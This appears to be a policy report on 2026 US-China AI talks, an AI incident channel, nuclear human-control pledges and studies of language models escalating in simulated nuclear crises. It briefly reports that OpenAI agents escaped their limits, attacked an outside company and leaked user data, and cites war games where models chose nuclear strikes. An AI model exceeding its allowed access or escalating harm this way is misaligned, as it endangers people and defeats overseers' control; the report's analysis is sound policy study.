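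The idea of an incident channel became prominent in September. Bessent focused on it when he met Chinese officials on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Chinese state media confirmed on 21 September that the two teams had discussed AI, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the wider trade consultations as candid and constructive.

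Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The American account of the results, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), came out late on the Friday night. It announced three things about AI, as Berkowitz reports:

- The two sides would call the technology "super intelligence", or SI. This is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI in general, and it does not imply that the AI is more capable than people.
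- A U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue would discuss risks and benefits, and would next meet by November.
- A bilateral channel would carry messages about SI incidents.

Berkowitz points out that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave little detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It also confirmed the channel and a dialogue in November, and added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on communicating in a crisis. AI was one item among many, and People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) starts its list with the general relationship, the hosting of each other's summits, and Iran.

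The two governments announced the channel about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended in mid-July, while the hotline memorandum took eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But the 1963 memorandum was a signed text that settled the technical details, and the September announcements left comparable details unsettled.

On 28 September, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

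Bessent gave the fullest description of the plan on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text released by the Treasury, the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. The governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. Bessent added that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

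Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called the agreement one of the major achievements of the trip.

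It is doubtful that the AI dialogue met in November as planned. On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue had begun, but also that the two countries were "currently establishing" it, in Xinhua's wording (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). The Board of Trade, which came out of the May summit to manage tariff cuts, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, which China's Commerce Ministry announced (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither AsiaOne's report on the Shenzhen results nor The Straits Times' report on the speech mentions a separate session on AI. The leaders' own meeting may have served as the November dialogue, since Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the new dialogue.

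Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, as the issues left for that meeting, and does not list any AI issues.

### What the two governments left out

Nothing agreed in 2026 would slow down either country's AI development, and ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to do so. When Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent had already said in June that America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

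The July attack doesn't seem to have changed Bessent's mind. On 8 September, two weeks after Wijk and colleagues showed how large it had been, he told an audience that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "nothing else would matter". ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes him as seeing "no day after tomorrow" if Beijing won. Anyone who believes this will consider a slowdown far worse than the hacking of a company.

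The agreements also set no global rules, since the channel and the dialogue involve only the two countries. Each government wants to influence what other countries do about AI, but on its own terms. Bessent said in May that the administration would put American best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". China's 28 partnerships, mostly with poorer countries, look like a rival effort to win followers. Global rules would require one side to accept the other's draft or both to write a new one. A message channel avoids that problem because it contains almost no rules.

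The third omission was computer chips. On Monday 16 November, just before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the best that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. DigiChina's contributors had written in May that China was holding up purchases because some officials feared becoming dependent on American technology. A deal on chips would therefore have had opponents in both capitals.

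Three days after the new restrictions, Trump and Xi still made their statement on military AI. Bessent told CNBC that competition for AI supremacy would not affect it, and argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The United States and the Soviet Union behaved similarly in 1963, when they signed the test ban and continued testing underground. The agreement could survive the competition because it did not require either country to give anything up.

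Washington was willing to restrict AI when it could do so alone. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds, and Anthropic had to negotiate to bring them back online. These controls were much more restrictive than anything in the agreements with China. The administration evidently accepted some burdensome measures but objected to those that might help China.

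### Whether the incidents caused the agreements

The United States and China agreed in May to hold talks, so the July break-in did not frighten them into talking. Officials were already planning a September meeting by 21 July, five weeks before the public learned that hundreds of agents had taken part in the attack.

The claim that a scare led to the talks is a little more plausible if the scare was Mythos. Lee thinks the model's limited release was at least part of the reason for the momentum before the May summit, and Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, agrees that it sharpened concern in both capitals. Officials' behaviour fits this account. Bessent called in the bankers and changed his administration's policy, and Chinese officials dropped some of their scepticism. However, the scare was about what the model could do, and nothing had yet gone wrong. A demonstration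 was enough to start the talks, without a near-miss like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis.

The best evidence that the July attack affected what the governments agreed is the change between May and September. In May the reports were about guardrails and best practices, while by September the most concrete result was a channel for reporting incidents. Bessent described alerts about incidents involving a country's own models, which fits the July attack much better than it fits Mythos, because the danger of Mythos was mainly that somebody would misuse it. The announcement also came a month after the two reports on the attack. An AI company had lost control of its agents for days, which is a good reason for each government to want a direct way to contact the other.

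However, the idea of a channel predated the break-in. Lee's account in May already included crisis communication as a likely subject of the protocol, and Triolo called for "crisis channels" in the same forum. Bessent also did not give the break-in as a reason in his November speech, as The Straits Times and Newsroom America report it. The break-in may have made the channel a higher priority, much as the missile crisis did for the hotline, which had also been proposed earlier.

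The United States and China might well have established their AI dialogue and message channel even without the incidents. After their trade war of 2025, the two governments spent 2026 setting up ways to manage their disputes. They created the Board of Trade and a similar Board of Investment, extended their tariff truce and agreed to a memorandum on military crises. The AI dialogue and message channel closely resemble these other arrangements. Bessent remarked that the two leaders had never met so often in a single year, and leaders need something to announce at every summit. Wang Zichen, a Beijing analyst, saw the September results as an attempt to make the new stability last by giving it institutions.

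These causes are hard to separate because Mythos, the break-in and the thaw in relations all happened within about six months. The thaw probably did the most to make an agreement possible, since the governments would have found it much harder to discuss AI at the height of the trade war. Mythos gave them the subject to discuss. The break-in probably mattered least, and most likely made a channel for incidents seem more urgent than the other options.

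The refusals are more informative about the argument than the agreements are. The event most likely to favour pooled development is a loss of control inside a leading laboratory, and the July attack was a small example. OpenAI's agents escaped their limits, attacked an outside company and then got into OpenAI's own systems. The American government could have concluded that a lead in AI was partly a danger to itself, but Bessent continued to describe the danger as a Chinese lead. A larger accident might change this, but losing control of AI agents for several days was not enough by itself.

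## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is the latest in a series of promises that people, not machines, will decide on the use of force. Most of the earlier promises concern nuclear weapons. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for limits on weapons, includes statements from every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine. An AI near-miss involving nuclear weapons would almost certainly produce more such promises, because they don't require any government to give up anything it has said it wants. Their value depends on how much of the process from sensor detection to launch they cover.

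### From a sensor to a launch order

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, computers and communications a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold a nuclear strike. Each country arranges it differently and keeps much of it secret, but the work falls into roughly five steps.

| Step | What happens | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites look for the heat of missile launches, and radars track objects in flight | Software classifies a signal as a missile or as something harmless |
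| Fusion of data | Staff combine the sensor readings with intelligence about the rival | A model condenses thousands of reports into one assessment |
| Options | Planners give the leader a list of possible responses | A model drafts the responses, ranks them or leaves some out |
| Decision | The leader orders a strike or does not | A model advises or, in the extreme case, decides |
| Transmission | Officers authenticate the order and pass it to the launch crews | Software routes and protects the messages or, in the extreme case, acts on them without waiting for a person |

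A promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons covers only the fourth step. A government could keep this promise while software identified the missiles, wrote the assessment and listed the possible responses. The leader would then choose freely, but perhaps based on evidence that nobody had checked.

Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued that the most serious risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe, more than from AI with authority over the weapons (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026). He included ordinary military intelligence and planning systems among these risks, because their output reaches the people who make nuclear decisions.

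Those ordinary systems are changing faster than the nuclear ones. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues on using AI to protect nuclear communications from hackers. The department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and it used AI for the first two in its recent operations in Iran. This is only partly reassuring, because intelligence analysis feeds the second step even if the software isn't counted as part of the nuclear system.

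The options presented to commanders matter as much as the evidence they see. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-written lists of responses that leave out more creative solutions (Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*). In October 1962, Kennedy answered Khrushchev's first letter and ignored the second, a response that a system ranking military options might never have listed.

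### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, but Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he did not fully trust the satellites, which had only recently entered service. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

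Petrov had no authority to launch anything. He worked at the first step of the chain, so a pledge of human control over launch decisions would not have affected his job. If the Soviet Union had replaced him with software that passed on every high-confidence warning, the Soviet leader would still have made the decision himself, as the pledge requires, but with a false report of an attack in front of him. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the same failure as the worst case for AI in early warning, and adds that people can't observe how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so a false conclusion may look accurate.

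Petrov also resisted automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment. Kimball notes that leaders under stress are prone to it, and that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. It helped Petrov that his system was new and he knew its faults. An officer would find it harder to doubt a system that had worked well for years.

Better software does not remove the problem, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and that the system never misses one but raises a false alarm once every 1,000 days. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. If better software cut false alarms to one every 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the real share would rise to about 9%. Ten alarms in eleven would still be false, but most officers would finish their posting without seeing one, so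 they would have little reason to doubt an alarm if it came.

Petrov had little time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take less than fifteen minutes. Once staff have detected and assessed the launch, a leader who wants to fire back before the missiles land has only a few minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six. AI could give leaders longer to think by speeding up detection and assessment. But the Pentagon wants faster processing for what it calls a "decision advantage", and Kimball expects AI-enabled warfare to shorten the time for human judgment. The effect depends on whether militaries use the time saved to think or to act sooner.

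### What governments have promised

Britain promised in June 2022 that, however it used AI, it would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons. That August it joined the United States and France in submitting a fuller statement to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the spring of 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to say the same, according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. China did so on 16 November, when Biden and Xi met in Lima.

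The main statements differ in what they cover and in what they ask of the human.

| Date | Parties | What the statement covers | The human's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | "human control and involvement" |
| November 2024 | United States, China | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | "human control" |
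| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | nuclear "command, control and communications systems" | "human control and oversight" |
| May 2026 | United States | "informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use | a human "in the loop" |
| November 2026 | United States, China (in Bessent's words) | "any military decisions that SI makes" | humans "involved" |

The 2022 wording is the broadest promise the governments themselves have made. "Informing" covers early warning, data fusion and the preparation of options, and "executing" covers the transmission of orders. But the word "critical" lets each government decide which actions count. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) describes the Biden–Xi declaration as an echo of the 2022 paper, but the declaration covers only the decision itself and omits the steps before and after it. That narrower scope may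 have been necessary to include China.

The Trump administration's version, from its report to this year's conference on the same treaty, restores "informing and executing" and adds that the rule applies "in all cases". But it leaves out "all actions", so one person somewhere in the informing stage might satisfy it. It also relies on the phrase "in the loop". Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a person is in the loop if the weapon needs a human to select and authorise its targets, and only "on the loop" if the weapon acts by itself while the human can stop it. That definition concerns weapons that engage targets and offers little guidance on systems that write assessments. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, the phrase has historically meant more in nuclear command, where the human also checked the system's information and dealt with technical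 faults, as Petrov did.

Congress added its own version in the defence act for 2025, which says AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in the last step of the chain, carrying out a president's nuclear orders. China said in a white paper of November 2025 that people must take "ultimate responsibility" and keep the relevant weapons systems under human control. Russia told the conference in 2026 that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. In 2024, though, it had opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition. India has said that nuclear decisions will remain under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle.

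Russia has a point about definitions. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, finds limited clarity about what states mean by "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop", "human control" or "meaningful human control". As a result, two governments can agree to the same wording but build different systems.

The UN General Assembly tried to extend the promise of human control beyond the launch decision. Its *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December as resolution 80/23, demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines that put this into practice and, if national security allows, to tell other governments how they do so. The resolution passed by 118 votes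 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it.

*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, which means that China, India and Pakistan abstained. The votes of Washington, London and Paris seem odd given their 2022 statement, which already covered informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. The resolution's text suggests some possible reasons. Its opening line calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which none of the three accepts as a basis for policy. It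 also makes a demand and asks for published doctrine, and a government may be willing to describe its own practice but not want the General Assembly to supervise it.

The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it, is both wider and weaker than the Biden–Xi statement. It covers conventional and cyber operations as well as nuclear ones. Under the wording AsiaOne quotes, no "major military operation" may begin unless a human is "involved". A nuclear strike is surely a major operation, but nobody has said what else is, and a government might not count a cyberattack that disables a radar for ten minutes.

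"Involved" is a weaker word than "control". Control implies that a person can refuse and knows enough to do so sensibly, but an officer who simply follows an on-screen instruction to press a button is also involved. Bessent's phrase "any military decisions that SI makes" is weaker still, since it implies that the AI decides and the human only takes part. He was speaking in a television interview, so the leaders may have chosen their words more carefully. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported a week later that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding probably adds to the 2024 statement rather than replacing it, since the United States reaffirmed its own nuclear policy in May and China's white paper still uses "control".

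All of these pledges are statements of policy, which a later leader could quickly withdraw. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it easy to disavow AI that launches weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

### What American and Chinese experts proposed

Two months before Shenzhen, two members of an unofficial US–China dialogue published more specific rules. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run the dialogue since 2019, and its work helps inform official talks. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the case that worried them, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and the government under attack has minutes to decide whether its rival ordered the interference.

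Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or be hacked, and the victim could struggle to tell whether an attack was accidental or ordered. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines that all parties would agree never to let AI cross. AI could not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

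These rules address the danger that one country's AI could disrupt the first steps of the other's chain, which a launch pledge does not cover. They are also somewhat easier to enforce. Nobody outside a government can see how its leader reaches a decision, but the victim of an attack on a command network has a fair chance of noticing it. The victim would still have trouble proving that no human had ordered the attack. Both rules appear to let a person order such an attack, which might be just as dangerous.

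Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for AI, so an American negotiator, unlike a Chinese one, would have no single obvious office to report to.

### Language models in simulated crises

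A machine-written assessment or list of options would most likely come from a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. Researchers have mostly studied how these models handle a nuclear crisis by having them play the leaders.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, tested five models in a 14-day simulation of eight imaginary countries, with one model playing all eight. Each model was run ten times in each of three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack). Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose a nuclear action, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training did so in about 7% of its actions,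 and once explained a strike with "We have it! Let's use it." No model showed a significant tendency to de-escalate over the 14 days. The models are long out of date, and the researchers called their work a proof of concept.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, got far more alarming results from newer models. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers through 21 games, six for each pairing and one for each model against itself. On each turn, both sides announced an intention, which they were free to betray, and then moved at the same time. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of a strategic strike on the other side's homeland. Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in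 64%. The models could also choose among eight concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, but none ever did.

GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. This is worrying because the command chain has a built-in time limit, although Payne admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them.

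He also built accidents into the game. A nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more violent than the player had chosen, and only that player learned it was a mistake. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less violent move. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Soviet commanders faced a similar problem in 1962, when they could not tell that an American plane had entered their airspace by mistake.

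The game's design explains some of this. The side that made the more aggressive move gained territory, and a side that got far enough ahead won. Conceding therefore tended to lead to defeat and escalating often helped, so the models may have escalated only to win the game.

A larger test without those incentives gave much lower rates. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They posed every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

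Part of the gap between 95% and 2% arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves, counting both players' moves. If each move carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap must come from the rules, the deadlines, the way each side responded to the other, and the models, which were not all the same.

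The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found may be a bigger problem in an adviser than their average result. All five runs of an escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

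Small changes in set-up also affect the results. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran a version of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model, Mistral 7B. Asking the model to consider de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%, and nuclear actions fell to zero. Making its output less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. By contrast, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike, but all nine in the test took part when the same choice appeared as a move in an academic game.

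None of these experiments shows what would happen in a real command centre. In all of them the model played the leader or answered a question, and Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The researchers did not test whether officers would follow a model's advice, which is where automation bias would appear. They used general-purpose models rather than military systems with their own instructions and data, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether 8% to 22% is a lot. The experiments do support the modest claim that a model's advice in a crisis can change with the deadline, the wording or a second request. That is a reason to care about the options step, which the Biden–Xi statement leaves out.

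### Whether anyone could hold a government to the pledge

Sceptics can fairly say that the launch pledge requires governments to give up little and that nobody can check it. In the threshold rule, c is close to zero, but so is e, the share of the danger removed, if no government meant to automate the decision anyway. Verification is hard because an inspector who knew enough about a command system to confirm that a human controls it would also know a good deal about how to disable it, which is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off at its most severe. Even full access might not show how much control a human has, because a leader could deliberate for ten minutes or approve the same software's advice in five seconds. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) accepts that agreements to restrict AI are hard to verify and recommends that states limit themselves instead.

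A state may gain from seeming to break the pledge. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat is more credible when it is backed by an automated system, because the leader has less power to back down. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a somewhat similar system, Perimeter, which could send launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership, although by most accounts a few officers still had to approve.

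One argument is that this pledge needs less verification than most. A country that launches on a false alarm risks being destroyed in retaliation, so it benefits from keeping people in charge even if its rival does not. By contrast, a country that limits its training of frontier models while its rivals do not falls behind. The argument weakens if a government comes to believe that the side that can launch faster will win.

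The second reply is that governments could promise practices instead of a principle. Kimball, who calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, proposes talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. A government could also promise to confirm any warning with two different kinds of sensor before it reaches the leader, as American practice already requires. It could promise to mark which parts of an assessment a model wrote, to keep a team that assesses the raw data without AI, or to insert false alarms into exercises and count how often officers catch them. Two governments could compare such procedures, and perhaps the exercise results, without showing each other any code.

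Perry World House adds two reasons to think this feasible. Private companies make much military AI, so the standards for testing it are already partly public, and an agreement can refer to them more easily than to a classified programme. Militaries also adopt new technology slowly, so rules written now would stay relevant for years. A rival could still lie about its procedures, but a specific lie is harder to sustain than a vague assurance. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers about how to put the principle into practice.

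Kimball's most ambitious suggestion, which has little to do with AI, is that nuclear-armed states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A leader who does not have to fire before missiles land can wait to find out whether the attack is real, so a misreading of satellite data by a person or a program matters much less. This would be harder for a government than making a pledge, because it would have to trust that enough of its weapons and communications would survive an attack. Serious false alarms at American warning centres in 1979 and 1980, which the press reported at the time, did not persuade the United States to accept that risk, and it still keeps the option of launching before missiles arrive.

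## Notifying other governments of AI incidents

In November 1979, an exercise program got into the live computers of an American warning centre, and the screens falsely showed a Soviet missile attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of the error from public statements and wrote to President Carter to complain. Governments would rather hear of such events directly from their rival, before they have drawn their own conclusions. AI incident notification is a duty or practice of promptly warning another government of a serious AI incident. The United States and China announced a channel for this purpose in September 2026. Its usefulness depends mostly on what happens before anyone sends a message.

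### From the event to the answer

Before one government can alert another, the developer has to detect that something has gone wrong and tell its own government. That government decides whether the event is serious enough to report and, if it is, sends a message. The other government then has to interpret the message and answer it.

Detection is hard because a developer may not know what its own agents did. Laboratories run huge numbers of AI agents during training and testing, mostly with nobody watching. Two months after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was still trying to establish the full scope of its agents' activity, as Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*. The same day, it disclosed that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. It had about 50 petabytes of records to review and had alerted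 more than 100 organisations by early October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026).

A developer that has found a problem may still not report it. A report can lead to lawsuits and bad publicity, and the company's lawyers will want to establish all the facts before disclosing any. Unless a law sets a deadline, waiting is easier than reporting.

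The government that receives the report needs people who can judge it. New York's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), less than four months before companies must start reporting to it. In Washington, departments share responsibility for AI, and any of them might want to hold back an embarrassing alert a week before a summit.

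For one government to notify another of an AI incident, someone must be monitoring the receiving end, and both governments need the same vocabulary. The United States and China don't yet share a name for the subject. China's Foreign Ministry calls their new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

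Finally, the recipient may misread the message. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond to an alert, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

These failures compound. If each of the five steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 59% of incidents would end in a proper answer. At 80% per step, about 33% would. If developers noticed only one serious incident in five, no improvement in communication between governments could raise the share above 20%.

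### Two nuclear precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War on 30 September 1971. Article 2 requires each to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The government that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless. Article 3 requires the same immediate notice when missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or when there are signs of interference with those systems. The two governments send urgent messages mainly over the hotline set up in 1963.

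The weakness of the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war is that the government with an embarrassing incident decides whether the incident created a risk of war. Article 3 arguably covered the false alarm of September 1983, when the Soviet satellite system reported five missiles. But the public heard about that alarm only in the 1990s, and there is no sign that Moscow told Washington at the time.

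The second precedent followed the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted the accident on the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms had gone off at a Swedish power station and Swedish diplomats had started asking questions. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later. The drafters could work from voluntary guidelines on reporting radioactive releases, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, had published in 1985.

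| | 1971 agreement | 1986 convention | 2026 US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Either government | The state with jurisdiction over the facility, even a private one | Either government, about its own models |
| Trigger | An incident that "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war" | A release, actual or likely, that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | A "serious" incident, undefined |
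| Who hears | The other party | Every state that may be affected, and the IAEA | The other party |
| Speed | "immediately" | "forthwith" | "promptly", in Bessent's description |
| After an alert | Either side may ask for more information | The sender must answer questions promptly, as far as reasonably practicable | Not stated |

Several features of the 1986 convention would suit AI. A government must report an accident even if a company ran the plant, which matters even more for AI because private companies build most frontier models. The convention also lets a state report before it understands what happened. The first notice gives the nature, time and place of the accident, and the state sends the cause, likely development and measurements as they become available. Under such a rule, a developer would have no reason to finish its investigation before telling anyone. Each state must also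 name a contact point available around the clock.

Both nuclear agreements cover near-misses. The 1971 agreement applies to a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon, and the 1986 agreement applies to a likely release of radioactive material.

Neither sets a deadline in hours or a measurable threshold. The IAEA helped to address the lack of a threshold in 1990 with a scale that rates nuclear events from 1 to 7. A scale for AI incidents would be harder to build, because instruments can measure radiation but not an agent's disobedience. The convention also makes it voluntary to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would probably exempt military systems in the same way, even though their failures are the ones a rival would most easily mistake for an attack.

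### What the September 2026 channel contains

The public terms are very short. The White House fact sheet announces "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" but does not define "incident", as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes. The best clue to the threshold is the American proposal of 20 September, which covered incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the time, China had not said whether it accepted the proposal, and nothing public shows that its eventual agreement included that threshold.

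The public statements also don't identify the staff or office that will receive messages, or set out what either government must do after an alert. In November Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi had called for closer communication on AI safety risks, but did not mention the channel. The omission may mean little in a short summary that also covered trade and Taiwan, but it leaves nobody outside the two governments able to tell whether the channel is working.

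Companies have no stated role, although they will nearly always know about an incident first. Stanciuc notes that before the September talks, the American side reportedly intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The announcements don't include this.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the political scientist Erica Lonergan classes the channel as a confidence-building measure. She points out that it has no enforcement or verification and doesn't change the balance of AI power. Bessent described a similarly modest purpose. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers and spoke of common goals and common threats, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

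An agreement to notify other governments of AI incidents needs a rule for when to report, because the first decision falls to an engineer or a junior official. The 1963 hotline had no list of emergencies, but it connected leaders who would decide for themselves when to use it. Vagueness does have some advantages at the start, since two governments that had tried to agree on a list in 1963 might still have been negotiating when the next incident came.

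### Domestic rules that could feed the channel

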